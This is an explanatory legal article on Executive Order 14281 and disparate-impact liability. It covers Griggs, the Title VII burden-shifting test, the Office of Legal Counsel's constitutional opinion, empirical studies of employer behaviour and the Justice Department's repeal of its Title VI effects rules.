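# Executive Order 14281 on disparate impact: its text, rationale and the administration's case

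## Disparate-impact law and the text of the order

Executive Order 14281 made it United States federal policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible". Donald Trump signed the order on April 23, 2025, and it appeared in the Federal Register as *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy* (2025). In civil rights law, disparate-impact liability is legal responsibility for a neutral practice that harms one protected group more than others without adequate justification, whether or not anyone intended harm. An employer's entrance test, a landlord's screening rule or a bank's scoring formula can create this liability. Disparate treatment, the more familiar kind of discrimination claim, requires proof that someone treated a person differently because of race, sex or another protected trait.

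A president's power over disparate-impact liability depends on where the liability comes from. Congress wrote some of it into law, the Supreme Court read some of it into older statutes, and federal agencies created the rest by regulation.

### From *Griggs* to the 1991 amendment

The doctrine dates from the Supreme Court's decision in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co* (1971), a case under Title VII, the part of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 that bars employment discrimination. Duke Power ran a generating station in Draper, North Carolina, with 95 employees, 14 of them Black. Until Title VII took effect on July 2, 1965, the company employed Black workers only in its Labor Department, where the best-paid job paid less than the worst-paid job in any of the four operating departments. Since 1955 it had required a high school diploma for anyone hired into a department other than Labor. In 1965, when it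 stopped confining Black workers to Labor, it began requiring a diploma for transfers out of that department. On the day Title VII took effect, it also began requiring new employees outside Labor to pass two aptitude tests.

Neither test measured the ability to learn a particular job. The passing scores were near the national median for high school graduates, so about half of all graduates would have failed. In North Carolina in 1960, 34% of white men and 12% of Black men had finished high school. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the agency that enforces Title VII, had found in another case that 58% of white candidates and 6% of Black candidates passed a set of tests that included these two.

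The lower courts found no intention to discriminate, and the justices left that finding in place. They noted that Duke Power paid two-thirds of the tuition for employees who went back to finish high school, but still ruled against the company without dissent. Chief Justice Warren Burger wrote that the Act covers practices that are "fair in form, but discriminatory in operation", and that the touchstone is business necessity, the employer's defense that a practice is job related and consistent with the needs of the business. Duke Power had no such defense because it had adopted both requirements without studying whether they predicted performance, and white employees without diplomas, hired before the rule, had continued to do the work well and win promotions.

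Burger also set limits. He wrote that Title VII does not guarantee anyone a job regardless of qualifications, and that it forbids discriminatory preference for "any group, minority or majority". Employers may use tests, as long as the tests "measure the person for the job and not the person in the abstract".

In 1989 the Supreme Court made disparate-impact cases harder to win. Under *Wards Cove Packing Co. v. Atonio*, an employer had only to produce some evidence of a business justification, and the worker then had to persuade the court that the justification was wrong. Congress responded with the Civil Rights Act of 1991, which added disparate impact to the text of Title VII for the first time and again required employers to prove business necessity.

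The resulting test, in subsection (k) of the U.S. Code's *§ 2000e–2*, has three steps:

1. The plaintiff singles out a specific practice and shows that it puts one group at a disadvantage by race, color, religion, sex or national origin.
2. The employer shows that the practice is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity".
3. If the employer succeeds, the plaintiff can still win by showing that a less discriminatory alternative exists, meaning another practice that would serve the same purpose with a smaller unequal effect, and that the employer refuses to adopt it.

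For the third step, Congress told courts to apply the law on alternatives as it stood on June 4, 1989, the day before the *Wards Cove* decision. The Supreme Court set out the same sequence in *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009).

### An invented hiring test

Suppose a company gives a written test to 300 applicants for warehouse supervisor. Of the 200 white applicants, 120 pass (60%), and of the 100 Black applicants, 36 pass (36%). The ratio of the lower pass rate to the higher is 0.6.

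Federal agencies have a rule of thumb for such ratios in the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which explain when an employer must show that a test or other selection procedure is valid. Five agencies issued the guidelines to create a single government position, and the guidelines took effect on September 25, 1978, according to questions and answers the agencies later published in the Federal Register (1979). Under the four-fifths rule, in the EEOC's *§ 1607.4* (2024), agencies generally treat a selection rate below 80% of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. The company's ratio of 0.6 is well below that threshold, and another 12 Black applicants would have had to pass for it to reach 0.8.

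The word "generally" allows exceptions in both directions. A smaller gap can count if it is significant both statistically and practically, and a larger one may not count if it is based on small numbers. Here the numbers are large enough that, if race had no bearing on the results, a gap this wide would turn up by chance roughly once in ten thousand such tests. At a firm where 12 of 20 white applicants and 4 of 10 Black applicants pass, the ratio is also below four-fifths, but two more passes among the Black applicants would erase the gap.

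So the plaintiff in the larger case probably clears the first step, provided the disparity comes from the test and not, say, a later interview. No court has found discrimination at this point, but the employer now has to justify the test.

The Guidelines describe several ways to do that. The company might show that supervisors who scored higher later made fewer safety and scheduling errors (criterion-related validity), or that the questions are a fair sample of supervisors' work (content validity). If the evidence holds up, the company may lawfully keep a test with a ratio of 0.6 unless the plaintiff succeeds at the third step. If the company never checked whether the test relates to the job, it is in the same position as Duke Power was.

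At the third step, the plaintiff might point to a practical exercise that predicts performance about as well, with pass rates of 58% for white applicants and 50% for Black applicants. An employer that refuses to switch to it is liable. If the plaintiff cannot find such an alternative, the employer wins despite the disparity in pass rates.

Subsection (l), which Congress added to Title VII in 1991, leaves employers free to change a test for all applicants but bars them from adjusting scores by race or setting a lower pass mark for Black applicants. Under subsection (j), nothing in Title VII requires an employer to give preferential treatment because its workforce is out of proportion to the population.

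The Guidelines direct employers to look for alternatives as part of a validity study, although Congress left it to the plaintiff to show one. They also contain a "bottom line" policy, under which agencies will usually not examine the separate parts of a selection process, or expect the employer to validate them, if the whole process shows no adverse impact. This gives an employer that would rather not pay for a validation study a reason to watch its racial totals, which is the part of the framework closest to what Trump complains of in the order. On June 9, 2026, the Office of Legal Counsel (2026), the Justice Department office whose legal opinions guide the executive branch but do not bind courts, concluded that the Guidelines adopt an unconstitutional reading of Title VII. The National Law Review reported that the EEOC's agenda projected a final rule rescinding them in November 2026, to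 take effect in January 2027.

### Where each form of liability comes from

Since *Washington v. Davis* (1976), the Supreme Court has required proof of discriminatory purpose to establish a violation of the Constitution's equal protection guarantee; unequal effects alone are not enough. Disparate-impact liability therefore rests on statutes and regulations, some of which support it much more clearly than others.

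In employment, disparate-impact liability is based on section 703(k) of Title VII, which only Congress can repeal and only a court can strike down.

In housing, disparate-impact liability rests on Supreme Court interpretation. The Fair Housing Act has no counterpart to subsection (k), but in *Texas Department of Housing and Community Affairs v. Inclusive Communities Project* (2015) the Court held, five to four, that the Act allows disparate-impact claims. The Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) can rewrite its regulation on how to prove such a claim, but it cannot overrule the decision. Disparate-impact claims for age discrimination in employment also rest on Supreme Court interpretation, but employers have an easier defense because they need only show a reasonable factor other than age.

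The president has far more freedom to limit disparate-impact liability under Title VI of the 1964 Act, which bars race, color and national-origin discrimination in federally funded programs. That liability comes from agency regulations, which agencies can repeal. The Supreme Court also held in *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001) that private parties cannot sue to enforce those regulations, so if the federal government stops enforcing them, hardly anyone else can.

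The law is least settled on credit. Disparate impact in lending, which lawyers call the effects test, comes from Regulation B, the rule that implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA). The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) can amend that rule through notice and comment, which means publishing a proposal and considering public comments before finalizing it. The Supreme Court has never decided whether ECOA would allow disparate-impact claims without the regulation.

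### The order, section by section

Trump argues in Section 1 that disparate-impact liability creates a "near insurmountable presumption of unlawful discrimination" wherever there are "any differences in outcomes in certain circumstances" among races, sexes or similar groups. He says it "all but requires" employers to engage in racial balancing, which means choosing people so that their racial make-up matches a target, and that it therefore violates the Constitution. He adds that fear of lawsuits leads employers to give up honest, job-related evaluations, so applicants miss the jobs that would suit them best.

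The order's account of the three steps is incomplete. Epstein Becker Green, a law firm that advises employers, pointed out that Trump leaves out the need for a statistically significant difference before an employer has to justify anything. The order and the accompanying White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Signs Landmark Order to Restore Equality of Opportunity* (2025), also omit the business-necessity defense. A defender could reply that "near insurmountable" describes what happens in practice. Since 1991 the employer has carried the burden of proof at the second step, validation studies cost money, and a cautious company may drop a good test before any judge sees it. That worry is reasonable, but it depends on how employers behave, and Trump offers no case or figure for it in the order. He credits his one quotation, about ending racial discrimination by ceasing to discriminate,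 to the Supreme Court. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote it in a 2007 case about assigning pupils to schools by race, in a part of the opinion that only three other justices joined.

Section 2 is the policy sentence. The instructions that follow come with these officials and dates:

| Section | Directive | Who acts | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Revoke presidential approvals of parts of the Justice Department's Title VI rules | The president, by the order itself | Immediate |
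| 4 | Deprioritize enforcement of disparate-impact provisions | All agencies | None |
| 5(a) | Begin repeal or amendment of every agency's Title VI disparate-impact rules | Attorney General | None |
| 5(b) | Report on federal rules and guidance, and on other laws and decisions, including those of the states | Attorney General, with all agency heads | 30 days (May 23, 2025) |
| 6(a) | Assess pending investigations, lawsuits and legal positions under civil rights laws | Attorney General and EEOC chair | 45 days (June 7, 2025) |
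| 6(b) | Evaluate pending proceedings on credit, housing, and unfair, deceptive or abusive practices | Attorney General; heads of HUD, the CFPB, the Federal Trade Commission and other responsible agencies | 45 days (June 7, 2025) |
| 6(c) | Evaluate existing consent judgments and permanent injunctions | All agencies | 90 days (July 22, 2025) |
| 7(a) | Determine whether federal law overrides state disparate-impact laws, or whether those laws have constitutional defects | Attorney General, with other agencies | None |
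| 7(b) | Issue guidance on access to jobs for applicants without a college education | Attorney General and EEOC chair | None |

Under the 1964 Act, an agency's Title VI rules take effect only once the president approves them. In Section 3 of the order, Trump withdrew the approval of July 25, 1966 for the Justice Department's rule against methods of administration that have a discriminatory effect. He also withdrew the approval of July 5, 1973 for the words "or effect" in the rule on choosing sites for facilities, and for two further provisions. One of those two does not impose disparate-impact liability, but permits recipients of federal money to take affirmative action even where they have not discriminated in the past. It is doubtful that withdrawing an old approval can by itself undo a regulation. Epstein Becker Green noted that federal law generally requires agencies to follow a set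 procedure when they change their rules. Section 5(a) provides the conventional route, and the Justice Department repealed its own provisions in December 2025.

In Section 4, Trump directs agencies to "deprioritize" enforcement of disparate-impact liability, which is weaker than telling them to stop it. His stated grounds are limited enforcement resources, the unlawfulness of disparate-impact liability and the policy of the order. He lists Title VII's central section among the provisions to deprioritize, but only "to the extent" that it includes such liability, so the priority of intentional-discrimination claims does not change.

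Each review in Section 6 ends with an instruction to "take appropriate action" in line with the policy. For a pending investigation, that can mean closing the file. Consent judgments and injunctions are court orders, however, so an agency that wants to be released from one has to ask the judge. Section 6(b) also mistakenly places the Fair Housing Act in Title VIII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964. The Act is Title VIII of the Civil Rights Act of 1968, and the order gives the correct public law number, so the intended statute is clear.

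Section 7(b) fits poorly with the rest of the order. It calls on officials to promote access to jobs for people without a college education, yet in *Griggs* the Supreme Court used disparate impact to strike down an educational requirement that had no demonstrated connection to the work. Lack of a degree is not a protected trait under federal law, so a rejected applicant who wants to challenge a needless degree requirement in court will often have to rely on disparate impact.

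The order does not mention artificial intelligence but still affects it, because software that ranks job applicants is a selection procedure like any other. Burrows (2026), who chaired the EEOC before Trump returned to office, argued in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* that disparate-impact law matters more as such tools spread, since they can reject qualified people for reasons that even the employer cannot explain. Discriminatory intent is hard to prove when an employer relies on a tool of that kind.

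### What an executive order cannot do

An executive order is an instruction from the president to the executive branch. A president can use one to set enforcement priorities, change the positions government lawyers take in court and start the process of rewriting regulations, but not to amend a statute, overrule a precedent or settle what the Constitution means. The law firm Epstein Becker Green described the legal effect of Executive Order 14281 on a private plaintiff's lawsuit as "de minimis, at best".

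Section 9(b) of the order requires officials to carry it out "consistent with applicable law", which for employment includes the disparate-impact test that Congress enacted in 1991. Under Section 9(c), the order creates no right enforceable against the government, so a company under investigation cannot go to court to make an agency obey it.

In the invented case, the EEOC may decline to pursue the warehouse company. A rejected applicant can still file a charge with the agency, wait for the notice that permits a private suit, and sue the company in federal court, where the judge will apply the same three steps as before April 2025. The applicant loses the help of the government's investigators and lawyers, which matters most to people who cannot afford their own. A Black resident who objects to the unequal effects of a federally funded program is worse off because, after *Sandoval*, that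 resident cannot sue privately under the Title VI rules.

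## The argument that disparate-impact liability forces racial balancing and violates the Constitution

Trump makes the case against disparate-impact liability in a few sentences of Section 1. Set out as premises, it goes like this:

1. Almost any way of choosing people has unequal effects on some protected group.
2. An employer whose practice has unequal effects faces a lawsuit that costs a lot and is hard to win.
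3. So employers make decisions by race until their numbers look safe.
4. A government that creates this pressure is causing racial discrimination, and equal protection forbids it to do through employers what it could not do itself.

The first three premises concern how the law works in practice and how employers behave, so evidence bears on them. The fourth is a claim about the Constitution. In its fact sheet, the White House dropped "all but" from the order's phrase "all but requires" and said that the theory requires "race-oriented policies and practices to rebalance outcomes along racial lines".

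### The Office of Legal Counsel's version

The fullest official statement of the argument is the Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), issued on June 9. The office concluded that Title VII's disparate-impact provisions are unconstitutional as the EEOC interprets and applies them, in response to a question that Andrea Lucas, the EEOC's chair, had asked in February.

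The argument's main example is *Ricci v. DeStefano*. New Haven, Connecticut, gave its firefighters a promotion exam, found that almost everyone who scored high enough for promotion was white and no one was Black, and threw out the results because it feared a disparate-impact suit. Firefighters who had done well sued for disparate treatment and won in the Supreme Court in 2009. The majority held that an employer may take such a step only with "a strong basis in evidence" that it would otherwise be liable, which New Haven lacked. The Office of Legal Counsel concedes in a footnote that the city had shown no real likelihood of liability, but argues that this supports its case, because the mere prospect of a suit was enough to make New Haven act on the basis of race.

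The *Ricci* majority decided the case under Title VII and left the constitutional question open. Justice Antonin Scalia, in a concurrence that no other justice joined, wrote that disparate-impact law puts a "racial thumb on the scales" because employers must look at racial outcomes and act on them. Scalia reasoned that if the government may not discriminate by race, it may not make others do so unless the law survives strict scrutiny. This test, the most demanding in constitutional law, requires the government's use of race to be narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. The office adopts nearly all of Scalia's reasoning.

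The argument's prediction about quotas draws support from two majority opinions. *Wards Cove* concerned an Alaska salmon cannery whose cannery workers were mostly nonwhite and whose other employees were mostly white. The Court held that those figures alone could not establish a disparate-impact case, because quotas would then be the "only practicable option" for many employers. In *Inclusive Communities*, the 2015 housing case, Justice Anthony Kennedy warned that without adequate safeguards, disparate-impact liability might lead people to consider race "in a pervasive way", which would raise serious constitutional questions.

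The newest authority is *Louisiana v. Callais*, an April 2026 decision on section 2 of the Voting Rights Act, which Congress had amended to forbid certain discriminatory results in elections. The Supreme Court nevertheless held that a plaintiff wins only when the circumstances support "a strong inference that intentional discrimination occurred". The Office of Legal Counsel wants the same rule for Title VII. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Office of Legal Counsel Concludes That Disparate Impact Liability Under Title VII*, an admiring commentary, interprets the office's opinion as a call for the Supreme Court to update *Griggs* as it had updated its voting-rights precedent.

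*Griggs* is a problem for this approach, because the justices accepted a finding of no discriminatory intent and still ruled for the workers. The office replies that the finding was controversial, and that Duke Power's segregated jobs and the timing of its tests indicated at least a serious risk that the company meant to discriminate. That is persuasive as history, but the justices did not rely on it. They wrote that Congress had aimed at the consequences of employment practices, "not simply the motivation".

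### Three limits on liability

The Office of Legal Counsel relies on constitutional avoidance rather than asking anyone to strike down subsection (k) of Title VII. Constitutional avoidance means reading a statute narrowly, where its words allow, so that it can be upheld. The office proposes three limits and says that the statute is constitutional only with all three.

Under the first, an employer can establish business necessity by showing only that a practice is "rational, convenient, or helpful" for a valid business purpose. The office presumes that background checks, aptitude tests, SAT scores and high school graduation requirements are job related, and would allow liability only for practices with no plausible connection to the work. Duke Power had required two of these, aptitude tests and a diploma. The office defends its loose reading of "necessity" by citing *McCulloch v. Maryland*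 (1819), in which the Supreme Court observed that "necessary" often means only convenient or useful. Subsection (k), however, requires the employer to "demonstrate" that the practice is job related. Congress amended Title VII in 1991 largely to put that burden back on employers, and the office's presumption would remove much of it.

The second limit is strict proof of causation. A worker must show, from the first court filing onward, that the challenged practice itself caused the disparity, rather than "external factors" or another of the employer's practices. The office has stronger support here, since Congress kept the *Wards Cove* requirement that plaintiffs single out a particular practice. But it omits an exception Congress added, which lets plaintiffs challenge a decision process as a whole if its parts cannot be separated for analysis.

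Third, the plaintiff must prove that an alternative would be equally effective, taking into account its cost and other burdens. If its cost or effectiveness is "reasonably debatable", the employer wins. The office cites *Wards Cove* for this, even though Congress told courts to apply the law on alternatives as it stood the day before that decision. It also cites *Watson v. Fort Worth Bank & Trust*, a 1988 opinion that predates *Wards Cove*, but only four justices joined the part it cites.

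### The warehouse test under the new limits

In the hypothetical about the test for warehouse supervisors, a company that had never checked whether the test related to the job would lose under the established three steps. It would win under the office's interpretation, because aptitude tests are presumed to be job related and the company can say that supervisors have to read schedules and safety notices.

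The applicant might not even reach that step, because the office does not explain whether unequal schooling counts as an external factor. If it does, an employer could answer almost any challenge to a written test by blaming the schools. The workers in *Griggs*, who came from a state with a long history of segregated education, would then have had trouble with their case.

The rejected applicant could also hope to win by pointing to the practical exercise, which predicts performance about as well as the written test and has a smaller gap in pass rates. Suppose the exercise takes more staff time to run.

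| Facts | Established three-step test | Office of Legal Counsel's limits |
|---|---|---|
| Company never studied whether the test relates to the job | Applicant wins | Company wins if a connection is plausible |
| Company has good validation evidence; no alternative exists | Company wins | Company wins |
| Practical exercise is about as good but costs more | Depends on the size of the cost and the evidence | Company wins |
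| Exercise is clearly as good and as cheap, and the company refuses it | Applicant wins | Applicant wins |

The first row matters most, because many employers have never validated their tests. In the last row, the company turned down a free improvement. The office says such a refusal does suggest a hidden motive, and it would leave cases like this to disparate-impact law.

### The attack on the EEOC's guidelines

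The Office of Legal Counsel applies these limits to two sets of rules. It objects to the Uniform Guidelines mainly for what they demand of an employer whose selection process has an adverse impact. By its count, the employer must document 34 "essential" elements for a criterion-related validity study and 19 for a content validity study. Employers must also work out which part of the process caused the disparity, a job the statute gives to the plaintiff. The Guidelines do not require validation where there is no adverse impact, but the office answers that an employer cannot know whether there is one until it has sorted its results by race.

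The complaint about paperwork is fair, but it is separate from the constitutional argument. The EEOC could shorten the list without taking a position on equal protection.

The second set, the EEOC's affirmative-action guidelines, is the office's most direct evidence that the federal government encourages employers to balance their workforces by race. The guidelines invite employers to examine their own practices and, if they find an actual or potential adverse impact, to adopt "goals and timetables" that take account of race, sex or national origin, even if they have not broken the law. The office concludes that this endorsement of racial preferences is far too broad to survive strict scrutiny, partly because the guidelines set no end date.

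That conclusion could be right without ending disparate-impact liability, since the EEOC can repeal its advice on voluntary plans without changing subsection (k). The Supreme Court allowed some voluntary plans in 1979 and 1987. The office writes only that "some might argue" that later cases have fatally undercut those decisions.

### The distance between the order and the opinion

In the order, Trump calls disparate-impact liability "wholly inconsistent with the Constitution", which would make it invalid under any reading of Title VII. The office argues more narrowly that the EEOC's interpretation is unconstitutional, but that a smaller form of liability remains lawful as a way to "smoke out" practices that probably reflect discriminatory intent. It also accepts that statistics can support a claim that an employer has a pattern or practice of intentional discrimination.

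Officials and commentators have not always kept to the narrower position. The Volokh Conspiracy ran a headline calling Title VII disparate-impact liability unconstitutional, without qualification. The Justice Department told businesses that they could use tests and background checks "without fear of violating Title VII" merely because of unequal results. But lawyers and economists interviewed for Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026) pointed out that the opinion cannot protect a company from private suits or state enforcement.

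The office's position is easier to defend than Trump's because a judge could accept it without voiding an act of Congress, but it still has to fit the statute's text. In 1991 Congress allowed damages for intentional discrimination but not for disparate impact, which suggests that it saw two different wrongs. If disparate impact were only a way to prove probable intent, it would be odd to deny damages to people who prove it. The office's best answer is *Callais*, in which the Court read a statute about results as one about likely intent. But the office itself describes the terms of that statute, section 2, as vague, whereas subsection (k) is quite specific about who must prove what.

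### "Near insurmountable" and the record in court

The office writes that nearly every job qualification has a disparate impact on one protected group or another. That is true if any difference counts. The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights' *Trump's Executive Order* replies, as Epstein Becker Green did, that only a significant disparity counts. This reply is weaker for very large employers, because a small gap among many thousands of applicants can be statistically significant, and federal appeals courts have disagreed about whether the gap must also be large enough to matter in practice.

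The best test of "near insurmountable" is how often defendants lose. Selmi (2006), in *Was the Disparate Impact Theory a Mistake?*, collected the employment cases available in a legal database for selected years between 1983 and 2002. Plaintiffs won 25 of 130 appeals (19.2%), but 15 of those wins only sent the case back for more proceedings. In the district courts, they succeeded in 25.1% of 171 cases, including those where they only survived a motion to end the case early. Among decisions on the merits, the rate was 16.9%. Other researchers had put the success rate for all employment discrimination claims at about 35%. Selmi did not test whether the difference was statistically significant, but found no sign that disparate impact was easier to prove.

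In half of the successful district court cases, the plaintiffs also won on disparate treatment, so disparate-impact law may have added little. Tests were the exception, and plaintiffs did well against them in the early years. Selmi thought an employer with no validation evidence at all would probably lose in most places. For that employer, Trump's phrase is exaggerated but has some basis. As employers began to validate their tests, courts increasingly upheld them.

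These figures are old, and they don't count suits that settled without a written decision or companies that dropped a good test because their lawyers worried about liability. The order also refers to "potentially crippling" liability. That is possible in a large class action, where back pay can add up, but it is less likely than in a suit over intentional discrimination because compensatory and punitive damages are not available.

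### Whether employers balance by race

Even a weak threat could change behavior if balancing were easy, so the third premise needs its own evidence. The worry is old and not confined to opponents of civil rights law. In *Watson*, Justice Sandra Day O'Connor feared that employers might adopt "surreptitious quota systems" to keep plaintiffs from making a statistical case. President George H. W. Bush vetoed a civil rights bill in 1990, saying it would encourage quotas, and Laffer (1991), in *The Danforth "Compromise"*, made the same prediction about the bill that became the 1991 Act.

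In *Sorting, Quotas, and the Civil Rights Act of 1991*, Oyer and Schaefer (2002) tested this claim. They reasoned that the Act could push employers in two directions. A firm with few workers from protected groups might hire more of them to look better in court (a quota effect). A firm with a high risk of discrimination suits might instead avoid hiring people who could later sue (a sorting effect). They found evidence consistent with sorting and no evidence of widespread quota hiring. They also did not find that the Act had helped to integrate industries with few protected workers. In *The Unintended Consequences of the ’91 Civil Rights Act* (2003), they reported that after the Act mass layoffs accounted for a growing share of the jobs that protected workers lost, with no such change for other workers. Employers worried about suits over individual firings might well turn to mass layoffs instead.

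This is the most direct evidence against the balancing claim, but it has two gaps. The 1991 Act also introduced damages for intentional discrimination, so the study cannot isolate the effect of disparate-impact liability. *Griggs* was already twenty years old in 1991, so if employers had begun balancing in the 1970s and continued, a comparison of the years before and after the Act would not show it.

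Some evidence also supports Trump's argument. Selmi found that many cities and other public employers seem to have welcomed disparate-impact suits, at least in part, as a way to diversify their workforces, and that some, for political reasons, chose not to defend their tests. In 1989 a National Academy of Sciences report recommended that the U.S. Employment Service adjust aptitude scores by race, even though its editors had concluded that the test was not racially biased. Adjusting scores this way is a clear form of racial balancing, and Congress banned it in the 1991 Act.

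A study of hiring at a retail chain complicates the first premise. In *Will Job Testing Harm Minority Workers?*, Autor and Scarborough (2004) followed 1,363 stores that switched from informal interviews to a computerized personality test between June 1999 and June 2000. Store managers received a color code for each applicant based on the 100-item test, and fewer than 1% of hires came from the bottom quarter of scores. Minority applicants scored significantly lower than white applicants, so one might have expected the stores to hire fewer of them.

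The racial mix of new hires did not change. Workers hired with the test stayed 10% to 12% longer, and the gains were about as large for minority workers as for white ones. The two economists' explanation is that a test harms minority applicants only if it rates them lower than the interviews it supplements do, and this one did not. If managers had kept the racial mix steady by hiring weaker minority candidates, the gains should have been smaller for minority workers.

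This result supports Trump's complaint that fear of lawsuits can keep employers from using useful tests, but it also undercuts the assumption that such tests must produce the disparities that lead to lawsuits. However, a personality test for shop workers is very different from a written exam for fire lieutenants, and the study did not measure whether legal risk affected anyone's decisions.

### Whether the Constitution forbids the liability

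Disparate-impact law does not necessarily compel racial discrimination, even if some employers respond to it by thinking about race. An employer that drops a pointless test, or replaces it with a better one, treats every applicant alike under the new rule. The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, citing the law professor Reva Siegel, distinguishes a race-conscious purpose from a rule that classifies people by race. Its example is Texas, which admitted the top 10% of students from every high school to its flagship university. The plan was meant to increase diversity, yet no Supreme Court justice questioned it in two cases about the university's admissions.

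The Office of Legal Counsel rejects that distinction. In its view, even a neutral change counts as intentional discrimination if the purpose is to alter the racial balance. The office cites a line from *Callais* about decisions in which race "played a role", and Justice Samuel Alito's dissent from the Court's refusal to hear a challenge to a Virginia high school's neutral admissions policy. Such a dissent is not law. *Ricci* also supports the opposite view on one important point. Kennedy wrote that an employer may consider, before giving a test, how to design it so that people of every race have a fair opportunity, but New Haven erred by waiting until it had seen who passed.

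*Inclusive Communities* is the closest the Supreme Court has come to deciding whether disparate-impact liability is constitutional. Several groups had argued in briefs that it is not. The law professor Samuel Bagenstos inferred from the outcome that the majority did not have serious constitutional doubts, because the Fair Housing Act does not expressly mention disparate impact and the Court still read the Act to cover it. Kennedy wrote that such liability "has always been properly limited" in ways that avoid the constitutional problem, which describes existing law more than it demands new restrictions. The office treats the same safeguards as constitutional limits on liability, and makes them stricter than Kennedy did.

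Bagenstos's inference is sound for 2015 but a poor guide to how the present Court would vote, since only two of the five justices in that majority still sit. Lawyers at the civil rights firm Relman Colfax wrote in May 2025 that no court had held disparate impact unconstitutional. The office cites no such holding either, though it can point to *Callais* and a June 2026 order in an Alabama redistricting case, *Allen v. Milligan*, in which the Court referred to "our colorblind Constitution".

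The constitutional argument depends largely on the purpose of disparate-impact law. Richard Primus, a constitutional scholar, distinguished two accounts of that purpose in a 2003 *Harvard Law Review* article on the conflict with equal protection. In the first, the law exists to catch intentional discrimination that nobody can prove directly. In the second, it exists to remove barriers left by past discrimination, whatever the present employer intends. The office quotes Primus for the first account and treats it as the only lawful one. In the Massachusetts Attorney General's *Multistate Guidance on Antidiscrimination Protections*, the attorneys general of 14 states say the law both exposes "well-disguised intentional discrimination" and removes unjustified barriers that no one intended.

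The second account is more ambitious, and its supporters have not always argued for it well. Selmi, who is sympathetic to plaintiffs, makes this point about *Washington v. Davis*. Black applicants to the Washington, D.C., police failed a written test at about four times the white rate, but the department was recruiting Black officers energetically and nearly half of its new recruits were Black. Selmi's best argument for holding the city liable despite this recruiting was that it had run the segregated schools that left many of those applicants less prepared, which no party argued to the Court.

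Disparate-impact law also does not formally favor minorities. The office says that white and male workers can bring these claims on equal terms, and cites *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2025), in which the Supreme Court refused to put an extra burden on majority-group plaintiffs in disparate-treatment cases. Equal access makes the law look less like a racial preference, but the office argues that an employer who fears suits from any group still has a reason to manage its workforce numbers by race.

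### Sex, age and disability

The constitutional argument is about race, but the office's three limits apply to all of Title VII. Religion Clause's *DOJ Opinion Says EEOC's Title VII Rules on Disparate Impact Are Unconstitutional* (2026) noted that the same rules cover religion, though plaintiffs seldom use them in religion cases. The difference has larger consequences for sex. The Supreme Court reviews sex classifications under a less demanding test than strict scrutiny, so the case for narrowing the statute is weaker, yet women would lose as much protection as racial minorities.

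Advocate Magazine's *Disparate-impact claims in employment and housing* describes a case in which Chicago's fire department gave applicants for emergency medical jobs a physical test that 98% of men and 60% of women passed. A trial judge accepted the city's defense of the test, but in 2016 a federal appeals court reversed and ordered a verdict for the women. If such a test needed only a plausible connection to the job, Chicago would probably win.

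The Office of Legal Counsel does not extend this argument to age. It notes that age is not a "suspect class" (a trait whose use by government triggers the strictest review) and that disparate-impact claims by older workers do not raise the same problems. Trump's order nevertheless told agencies to deprioritize enforcement of every statute that includes disparate-impact liability, and it named age in its instruction to look for defects in state laws.

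The argument does not fit disability well either. Disability is not a suspect class, and the Americans with Disabilities Act requires employers to treat disabled workers differently when they need a reasonable accommodation. The Act also bars job standards that screen out disabled people unless the standards are job related and consistent with business necessity, and an employer that drops such a standard has not sorted anyone by race.

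## How the Justice Department and the EEOC carried out and defended the order

The administration did not wait for a court to accept its constitutional argument. It had the freest hand under Title VI, where disparate-impact liability existed only in agency regulations. On December 10, 2025, the Department of Justice (2025) repealed its own, in a final rule that Attorney General Pamela Bondi had signed five days earlier and that took effect at once. Police forces and others that receive the department's grants now answer to it under Title VI only for intentional discrimination. It will no longer investigate complaints about unequal effects, as the lawyers Hartz, Henthorne and colleagues (2025) told clients in *DOJ Eliminates Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VI. What's Next?*

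### What the Title VI rule removed

The department changed four provisions of its regulation:

| Provision | What it did before | Change |
|---|---|---|
| (b)(2) | Barred criteria or methods of administration with a discriminatory effect | Deleted |
| (b)(3) | Barred choosing sites for facilities with a discriminatory purpose or effect | "Or effect" deleted; the ban on discriminatory purpose remains |
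| (b)(6) | Required affirmative action by recipients that had discriminated, and allowed it for others | Deleted |
| (c)(2) | Covered some job discrimination even where the federal money was not meant to provide jobs | Deleted |

Trump's order had withdrawn approval only from the part of (b)(6) that allowed affirmative action without past discrimination. The Justice Department also deleted the part that required it after past discrimination, reasoning that the Constitution sometimes permits such remedies but does not require them. For (c)(2), the department relied on Title VI itself, which bars agencies from acting on employment practices unless a main purpose of the funding is to provide jobs.

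### *Sandoval* and the meaning of the statute

Most of the department's legal case comes from *Alexander v. Sandoval*. Alabama offered its driver's license exam only in English, and Martha Sandoval sued under the Justice Department's rule against policies with discriminatory effects, arguing that the policy excluded people by national origin. She won in the lower courts. In 2001 the Supreme Court ruled against her, five to four, without deciding whether the policy was discriminatory. The majority reasoned that Title VI forbids only intentional discrimination, so the right to sue under the statute does not extend to regulations that also forbid unintentional discrimination.

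The department concludes that the regulations were probably never lawful. Congress authorized agencies to issue rules that "effectuate" Title VI, and the department argues that a rule against conduct the statute permits does not effectuate it. The department also relies on *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), in which the Supreme Court stopped deferring to agencies' interpretations of unclear statutes and wrote that each statute has a single best meaning, fixed when Congress enacted it.

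Nobody in *Sandoval* disputed that the statute prohibits only intentional discrimination. The Court left open whether agencies may go further by regulation. Justice Scalia, writing for the majority, acknowledged that five justices had accepted such regulations in a 1983 case. He found their view in "considerable tension" with the Court's precedents, but the majority assumed the regulations were valid because Alabama had not challenged them.

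The date of the first Title VI regulation with an effects test also weakens the argument from original meaning. The department says the regulation came out on December 4, 1964, five months after Congress passed the Act. In *Loper Bright*, the Court recognized that judges have traditionally given special respect to interpretations that agencies adopted around the time of enactment and then kept. Brian Willett, a lawyer who advises recipients of federal money, described the repeal as a departure from how both the department and the courts had understood Title VI.

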